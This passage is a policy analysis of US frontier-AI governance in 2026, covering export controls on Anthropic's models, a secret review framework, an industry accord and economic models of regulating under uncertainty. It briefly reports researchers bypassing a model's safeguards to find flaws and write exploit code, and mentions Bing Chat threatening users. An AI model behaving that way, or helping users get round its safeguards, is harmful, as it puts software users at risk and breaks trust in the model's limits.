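Unlike the executive order, the controls were binding, and BIS could enforce them. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. Export control law also exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, so Anthropic had few quick ways to contest the letter.

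The government's reasons are still disputed. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reported that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Kessler declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk evaluation.

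A third account comes from a single-source report, mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in government had raised this with the company. Anthropic also said the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the letter doesn't show which explanation is right.

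Pre-release testing had not prevented the dispute. Anthropic says the US government and other organisations together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The executive order would not have helped either, because it covers access before release and has no procedure for problems found afterwards.

In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had blocked most uses of Amazon's method, though this meant refusing more harmless requests. It had also promised the government information about misuse and earlier access to models that could affect national security.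 Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the administration had disclaimed any licensing system four weeks earlier.

### The request to OpenAI and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. The company had planned to release the model to everyone at once. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which began "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

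OpenAI described this as a request and cited no legal authority for it. The company could probably have refused, formally, but it had just seen a rival lose access to its two best models. When a congressman later asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

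The agencies finished the review framework on 1 August, 60 days after the order. Two days later, CBS News reported that a White House official had confirmed this but would not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Stan (2026) recounts in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

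The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether companies that follow it may share their models with other governments. The question about sharing may already matter. ITPro has reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before the model's September release, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The framework may have played no part in this, since the institute had also paused its riskiest cyber tests at the time.

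### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) announced a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It reaches further into how a developer is run than the June order did, but it set no dates.

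Company leaders agreed to deadlines 65 days later, on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. The government calls it the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

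These commitments are modest. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date has been set for the audit to finish. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to keep the client happy. Still, a fixed date makes it easier for journalists and Congress to ask in January which companies have kept their promises. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but a company that lied to customers about complying might break consumer protection law.

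| Step | Legal basis | Who could enforce it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | President's authority over federal agencies | The president, over agencies only | About two months after Mythos Preview |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | BIS | Three days after Fable 5's launch; lifted after 18 days |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None cited | Nobody formally | Twelve days until the reported approval |
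| Review framework, 1 August | Executive Order 14409 | Nobody under the order; terms unpublished | 60 days |
| Accord with six companies, 29 September | Voluntary agreement | Nobody | Deadlines followed after 65 days |

### What speed bought

The US government had a review process for frontier models within four months of Mythos Preview, whereas the EU needed more than three years to agree on its AI Act. The US could apply its process to models that companies were about to release. Early access also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. The order extends this help to organizations that could hardly arrange it themselves, such as rural hospitals and local utilities.

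The amount of danger the export controls averted is harder to judge. They led Anthropic to close most of the gap that Amazon's researchers had found and to begin work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to grade such bypasses. But if Anthropic is right that other models could already do the same things, an attacker lost very little during the 18 days. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument, and the government has not published the findings that might refute it.

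Discretion also let officials reverse themselves quickly. Collingridge valued decisions that people can correct easily, and a control that officials can impose with one letter and lift with another seems to fit. The reversal disrupted others more than it did the government. Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, and a manager at the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on models that can disappear from the market.

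The administration has its own reasons for keeping the scheme voluntary. The executive order presents American leadership in AI as the result of refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It proposes working with companies so that the best and most secure technology reaches users quickly. When Trump called off the May signing, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to endanger its lead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised cooperation over regulation at the September announcement. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

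A voluntary scheme also has practical advantages. It can start before officials know enough to write good rules, and they can change its terms when a new model surprises them. Companies are probably more willing to share secrets with an agency that cannot fine them for what it learns. But the case for a voluntary scheme is weaker if companies join because they fear an export control letter, since they then have the same reason to be guarded as under a mandatory system.

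### The objections to rule by discretion

The easiest objection to understand is secrecy. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that because the NSA's criteria are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will be covered, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they usually can on federal standards. It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them and hostile states might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But these reasons don't apply to the framework's procedures, which are also secret. The government could publish who reviews a model, how long the review lasts and what right of reply the developer has, without revealing the questions.

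Secrecy also hides which theory of risk officials are applying. Hoefer distinguishes two. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have the same ability. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is relevant only under the incremental-risk approach, where it succeeds. The capability-based approach would cover nearly every frontier model, but it is easier to apply and lets the government act before an ability has spread too far to contain. CAISI already tests models, so the government has some of the expertise it would need for either approach, but it has no published standard linking a test result to a restriction.

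Critics also object that too few people can check these decisions. The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this style of government "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the term to the June restrictions, which the administration imposed with available powers and lifted through informal negotiation.

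The concern about accountability crosses party lines. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that officials' power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free speech. The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other.

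No evidence has emerged that officials have done this, and the center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without published findings, outsiders cannot easily tell a security measure from retaliation. Clearer rules would also help honest officials defend justified restrictions.

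The center calls the whole arrangement "de facto licensing", which goes a little far given that the public evidence is one binding control on two models and one request that OpenAI followed. The order's disclaimer prevents officials from reading the section it appears in as a licensing power, but it does not remove their powers under other laws, so the letter to Anthropic did not breach it. The center's argument about incentives is stronger, because a developer that knows BIS can disable its product within days has good reason to seek approval first, whatever the order calls the process.

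Large companies may also gain from the arrangement. Those that have seen the framework can plan their testing and launch dates around it, while smaller developers have to guess. Early access to models could also give the companies chosen as trusted partners an advantage over their competitors. Many small developers will never train a model capable enough for the NSA to designate, so the unpublished terms may make little difference to them. The terms matter more to developers of open-weight models. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so if the benchmark stays fixed, an open-weight model could cross it soon after the first closed model does.

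The events of 2026 support the charge of instability fairly well. Within six weeks the White House cancelled an order, signed a shorter version, effectively shut down two models and released them again. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that cancelling the order would leave officials to improvise in a crisis, with a high risk of overreach. Trump had signed an order by the time the letter reached Anthropic, but officials still improvised, partly because the framework was unfinished and partly because it covered a different stage of a model's life. Companies also cannot count on the present terms lasting, because this president or the next can revoke the order and the accord is not binding.

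Ramzanali and Lenhart trace these troubles to "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government regulates new technology with laws written for other purposes. They adapted the phrase from "technical debt", the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for shortcuts that let a team ship software on time but make later changes harder. Some debt is reasonable when there is a deadline to meet, but it becomes a problem when a government keeps patching old laws and never overhauls them.

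The June export controls, for example, relied on law that Congress wrote mainly for goods, files and technical data that pass from one party to another. Fable 5's customers instead send requests continuously and receive answers from Anthropic's servers. Hoefer asks whether the export is then the model's weights, each answer or the ability itself. The law also divides users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who might misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, it would have had to bar its own foreign engineers from Fable 5 but could have let an American criminal keep using it.

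A law written for frontier models would avoid that mismatch, although its definitions would also start to go out of date. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, and both want Congress to set the terms. Anthropic asks for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The center would make the power temporary, require the government to disclose when it uses the power, and let courts review that use.

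## When to regulate while the evidence is incomplete

Regulating early makes sense when a harm would be hard to undo and lawmakers know a rule that would probably prevent it. If people could still correct most of the harm later, or nobody yet knows which rule would help, it makes sense to wait. The fast pace of foundation model development makes the choice harder, because it leaves less time to correct a harm and makes an early rule less likely to prevent the harm it was written for.

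### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help governments with the evidence dilemma, which they say arises because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.

A 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025 has since described the same problem. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts more weight on the danger of acting late, because by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decisions that depend on it. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, which makes the agreement between the two reports less striking.

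Evidence is scarce partly because developers hold most of it. The panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Tests also become less informative over time, because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training and many tests soon become too easy. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

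The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends testing models on realistic tasks, examining what happens inside them, and monitoring them after release. All three require money or access that outside researchers often lack.

There is also little evidence about which remedies work. According to the panel, governments and companies already use more than 40 types of governance instrument but rarely measure whether these work. A lawmaker therefore has to guess both how large a danger is and how much a given rule would reduce it.

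The panel's mandate does not include recommending policies, but when UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched its report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That advice is reasonable only if an early rule would do more good than harm, and the panel's findings do not settle whether it would.

### Why waiting can have a value

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers when a society should develop a natural area that it could never restore.

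Suppose that developing a valley is worth 60. Left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, so its average value is 50. A planner who had to decide for good today would develop it. But if a study will reveal the true value next year, the planner can keep the valley when it is worth 100 and develop it when it is worth nothing:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

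Waiting a year is worth 20 more than developing at once, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value. It comes entirely from being able to use new information, so even a planner who does not mind risk should want it.

Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible in the same way, which seems to favour restricting releases until researchers know more. But the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible. A company that has paid to rebuild its software to comply with an AI rule cannot recover the money if lawmakers repeal the rule a year later. Quasi-option value can therefore be a reason to delay either a release or a law, depending on which would be harder to reverse.

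Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model economy, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one is mildly good news. If μ is the estimated probability that a disaster will happen, it changes over time as

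dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one were coming. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years. Ten quiet years then lower μ only to about 13%, and 20 quiet years lower it to about 8%.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. By the paper's formula, the faster-improving technology should start to spread earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

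There are two reasons a better technology should spread more slowly. First, its potential damage grows with its abilities. Second, when benefits are growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of any damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

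These figures are no guide to how many years a real rollout should take, because they rest on assumed values, such as damage of one to five times a sector's output, and because more than a billion people already use conversational AI every week. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution in interpreting the results. Their reasoning about irreversible damage is more useful than the timetable, but it assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology.

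In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that testing can reveal AI's harms before people use it. He calls this kind of testing "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. Lab learning suits medicines and building materials, which behave similarly in tests and in use. It suits AI in schools less well, because the effects depend on how students and teachers change their behaviour over several years. If people can learn about harms only by doing, a slow rollout also slows learning.

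A small example in the style of Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. People value results in the second period at 90% of results today. Adopting AI everywhere at once has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period, which looks like a bad bet. But full adoption also reveals whether the damage is real. If it is, people stop using AI, and if it is not, they gain another 1. The total is

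−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

so the trial is worth its expected loss. If people could not stop, they would face the same expected loss again in the second period, and the total would be −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should slow down to learn more, while a mildly pessimistic one may still want a limited trial.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their advice suits different kinds of harm. An employer can stop using a hiring tool that turns out to discriminate, and the discrimination may become visible only after thousands of people have applied for jobs. Both points favour early use with close monitoring. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, learning from its use would mean waiting for an attack, so laboratory tests are the only acceptable way to learn and the case for delay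 is much stronger.

### A worked example of acting early or late

Suppose a rule costs 10 and there is a probability of 0.2 that a technology will do harm of 100. A government can adopt the rule now and prevent the harm altogether, at a cost of 10. Or it can wait until the truth is clear and adopt the rule only if the danger is real, but by then it can avert only a share r of the harm. The expected cost of waiting is

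0.2 × (10 + 100(1 − r))

If a late rule could still avert 90% of the harm, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4, compared with 10 from acting now. If it could avert only 30%, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.2 × (10 + 70) = 16. The two choices are equal when a late rule could avert 60% of the harm.

This assumes that lawmakers know in advance what an effective rule looks like. Suppose instead that an early rule has a 30% chance of missing its target, in which case it averts nothing. Acting now then costs

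10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 16

and is cheaper than waiting only if a late rule would avert less than 30% of the harm.

| Share of harm a late rule can avert (r) | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now, if the rule is sure to work | Cost of acting now, if the rule has a 30% chance of missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 16 |

If m is the chance that an early rule misses, acting now costs 10 + 20m and waiting costs 22 − 20r. Acting now is therefore better whenever

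r + m < 0.6

Faster technological change lowers r, because more people and products depend on a model by the time the evidence arrives. It also raises m, because lawmakers are more likely to write a rule for models that developers have since replaced. Speed is therefore a reason both to regulate early and to wait, and a government cannot decide between them knowing only that AI is moving fast. A low r corresponds to the problem of power in the Collingridge dilemma, and a high m to the problem of information.

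The case for acting early is stronger when officials can easily correct the rule. Suppose a late rule could avert 30% of the harm, and a government could still adopt it if its early rule failed. Acting now would then cost 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × (10 + 70) = 14.8, slightly less than the 16 for waiting. Without the chance to correct the rule, both options would cost 16. The gain is small because the correction comes late.

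### Disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive

Experts disagree widely about how long governments have to act, which partly determines how much harm a late rule could avert. Bengio and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, consider several paths to 2030 plausible. AI progress could slow or level off, for instance because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

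Even people who expect recent trends to continue can reach very different conclusions. Segreto gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of task a model can complete, which is the slow end of the four-to-seven-month range that the UN panel cites for certain software tasks. Over two years, doubling every four months would multiply the length by 64, while doubling every seven months would multiply it by about 11. A system that can complete a one-hour task today would then be able to complete a task of eight working days at the faster rate, or about one and a half working days at the slower rate.

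Some of the disagreement is about whether anyone can make such forecasts. The company scientists who signed Clark's statement think the leading labs could be close to automating AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, are sceptical of attempts to estimate the probability of dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their reason: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

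Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. One such surprise cannot show that experts always underestimate the pace of progress, but it is a reason not to rely on forecasts that suggest regulators have plenty of time.

In the worked example, an official who expects slow progress might put r at 0.9 and the cost of waiting at 4. A colleague who expects advanced AI within a few years might put r at 0.3 and the cost at 16. Someone who considers both views equally likely would put the cost of waiting at 10, the same as the cost of acting now with a reliable rule. Uncertainty about timing is therefore not a good reason to act as if there were plenty of time. An unreliable early rule would still be hard to justify under this uncertainty, because it would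 cost 16, more than waiting.

### What rules have cost Europeans in access to models

Some of the downsides of regulating can be measured. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these models later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

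The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 cases. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models.

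The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index at the time. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it held first place, although developers in the EU could use it through Anthropic's API from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no company delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

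GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. This is only weak support for the Act, because its duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A company might hold back a model in 2027 because of fines that did not exist during that period.

The study has other limits. It has not gone through formal peer review, and GovAI calls its judgements about causes tentative because companies rarely explain a delay in full and have some reason to blame laws they dislike. A count of delays also doesn't measure what users lost by waiting or gained in privacy. A 71-day wait for a new chatbot may make little difference to most people, while a model that never arrives could matter a lot to a company that had planned a product around it.

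The findings are also better evidence about old rules than about early AI rules. The EU adopted its data protection regulation, the GDPR, in 2016, long before companies sold chatbots built on foundation models. The UK has broadly similar law but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. So regulators could probably have avoided some of the delays by explaining sooner what the existing law required, without changing it.

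Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. In the worked example, this would mean adding the cost of delays to the cost of the rule. If delays raised the rule's cost from 10 to 12, the break-even point for a reliable rule would fall from r = 0.6 to r = 0.52, so waiting would be better somewhat more often.

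### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution say that a lack of proof should not stop governments from acting against serious harm. In 2023, for example, an open letter asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Carvão and colleagues note that supporters often point to social media, which they say damaged mental health and democracy while lawmakers left it largely unregulated. Opponents of precaution point to the 1990s, when light regulation helped the internet economy grow.

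In the worked example, precaution does well when the harm would be hard to undo and the rule is reliable, but badly when the harm is unlikely. If the probability of harm were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the expected loss from waiting would be at most 2.2, even if a late rule could avert nothing, so an early rule that costs 10 would never be worth adopting. If the harm is 100 and nobody could reduce it later, even a perfectly reliable early rule is worth adopting only when the probability of harm is above about 9%.

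Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. If nobody can estimate the probability of losing control of AI, nobody can show that it is above 9%. But the threshold falls as the harm grows. It is about 1% for a harm of 1,000 and would be far lower for human extinction. Many supporters of precaution would also reject the averaging, because later good luck cannot make up for extinction. Precaution is most persuasive for a few dangers of this kind and much less so as a general rule for AI.

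### The case for waiting, and its weak point

Others want governments to hold back until the evidence is stronger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should first understand the marginal risk of AI, or the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

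People have also cited incomplete evidence to argue against rules on near-term harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI.

Waiting is clearly the better choice in the worked example if a late rule could avert 90% of the harm. But the example assumes that the truth comes out in time. Suppose that officials who wait discover a real danger in only half of the cases, and suffer the full harm of 100 in the other half. Waiting then costs

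0.2 × (0.5 × (10 + 10) + 0.5 × 100) = 12

which is three times as much as before and more than the 10 for acting now with a reliable rule.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the evidence will emerge on its own. Companies publish what suits them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users, but Microsoft fixed the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. For example, a model trained not to insult a group of people can still make subtly biased associations about them.

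A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this success helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nine years without a disaster would likewise make one seem less likely. That inference is sound if the danger stays the same, but it is a poor one for AI because each new AI model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

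Calls for more evidence also invite suspicion because tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also complain that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to technology companies that it did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. Tobacco companies' demands for proof were dishonest mainly because good evidence already existed, whereas the evidence for some AI risks is thin. The UN panel, for instance, concludes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

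### Resilience and rules that produce evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can absorb shocks it did not foresee. Gans describes similar measures as a form of insurance. A government can invest in cybersecurity, retraining for workers and trusted sources of information before it knows which harms will occur. Gans also suggests a digital library of historical documents with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later recognise AI-made forgeries. *Radical Optionality* makes the related argument that governments should now build up their capacity to regulate AI, whether or not transformative AI turns out to be close.

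In the worked example, resilience reduces the size of the harm, and it is most valuable when governments expect to regulate late. If it halved the harm from 100 to 50 and a late rule could avert only 30% of what remained, the loss from waiting would fall from 16 to 9, so resilience measures would be worth up to 7. If a late rule could avert 90%, halving the harm would reduce that loss by only 1.

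The great advantage of resilience is that nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous or when. Better protection for hospital computers helps against human hackers, today's AI agents and future threats. But resilience does little for a job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects, and it may fail against an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control. Gans argues that if people can learn about harms only by using AI, and can still stop using it, protection against harm makes it less valuable to find out early whether the harm is real. A government that feels well protected may therefore have less reason to look for problems.

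Casper and colleagues propose that regulation should first aim to gather information. They list 15 goals for rules that would help officials find, study and debate risks, and argue that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all have ample room to adopt more such rules. Postponing these rules for lack of evidence would be self-defeating, because governments would use them to get that evidence.

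Many of those who want strong evidence could accept this. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise set a high standard of proof only for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for less committal measures. A year later, many of the same researchers published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), in which they argue that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They treat disagreement among experts as a reason to speed up research, not to do nothing.

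The worked example shows how much such rules could be worth. If early warnings raised the share of harm that a late rule could avert from 30% to 70%, the cost of waiting would fall from 16 to 8, so any reporting duty that cost less than 8 would be worthwhile. An improvement from 30% to 40% would be worth 2. Better information could also make the eventual rule more accurate, but this gain is not counted in the example, where late rules are assumed always to work.

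These benefits depend on someone acting on the information. An office gains little from hundreds of reports if it has too few staff to read them. Developers may also write down less if they fear their records will end up in court. A warning comes too late once a company has published the weights of a model that can help people make a biological weapon, so a government needs the evidence before such a release or has to decide without it.

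## How near-term harms and long-term risks compete for lawmakers' time

Near-term harms and long-term risks compete most directly for committee time, political capital and space in a single bill. In the United States, far more state laws address near-term harms, and candidates talk about these harms more. Yet the two most prominent AI safety proposals in Congress in 2026 dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. Both would have overridden state laws in return for federal oversight of frontier models, and neither had become law by the November midterms.

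### What lawmakers have to divide

In the summer of 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. He wanted to focus on child safety legislation, so he cancelled a markup scheduled before the August recess, Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A committee usually holds a markup to amend a bill and vote on it before the bill reaches the full House or Senate.

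Child safety legislation was stuck too. According to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, the House advanced a package in June that lacked the Senate's support, largely because it left out a "duty of care", which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harms to children. Lawmakers could not resolve that disagreement by setting AI safety aside for a few weeks.

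Agency budgets are a second limit. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, has $15 million a year. A House draft would have authorised $100 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The extra funds would not come directly from the budgets of the state attorneys general who enforce consumer law. Specialists are harder to share, because the same person could test whether a model helps with weapons or how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

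Some duties could address both near-term harms and long-term risks. One reporting system could cover both a stolen model and a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm herself. But lawmakers often draft such duties narrowly. Under the House draft, auditors would have examined how developers limit cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but not how their products treat children or job applicants.

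### Why near-term harms usually get more attention

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. Near-term harms meet the first condition more easily than long-term risks because people can name their victims.

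Lawsuits help make those victims visible. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from unions, consumer groups and child safety groups, cites the agreement by Google and the chatbot company Character.AI to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A lawsuit gives lawmakers a family, a defendant and documents to consider, but nobody can yet sue over a pandemic that a future model might help cause.

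Local costs also draw lawmakers' attention to near-term harms. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship by linking high utility bills to data centres, which she said should "pay their fair share". Voters see an electricity bill every month, but a politician who helps to prevent a disaster gets little credit because nobody sees it happen. Members of the House also face an election every two years.

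States have passed more laws on near-term harms than on long-term risks. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that it would have blocked at least 200 laws related to automation, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). These ranged from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles. A year later, only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier safety.

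That is a ratio of more than 60 to one, but it is a crude measure of attention. Many of the 200 laws probably have little to do with foundation models, and a single frontier law in California can reach most of the leading American developers. Congress has shown a lot of interest in chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists five major chatbot proposals.

Lawmakers do not give all near-term harms equal attention, and they seem to care more about visible victims than about how soon a harm occurs. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main federation of American unions, wrote to senators to oppose the moratorium, and its examples included worker surveillance, firing by algorithm and wage manipulation. People may never learn that software has treated them this way. Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Colorado has since replaced its contested law on algorithmic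 bias with lighter requirements.

### What puts long-term risks on the agenda

Long-term risks usually need a striking event to get lawmakers' attention. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a House bill to override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and Bullock reports that Trahan gave the announcement of Mythos and its cyber abilities as her reason.

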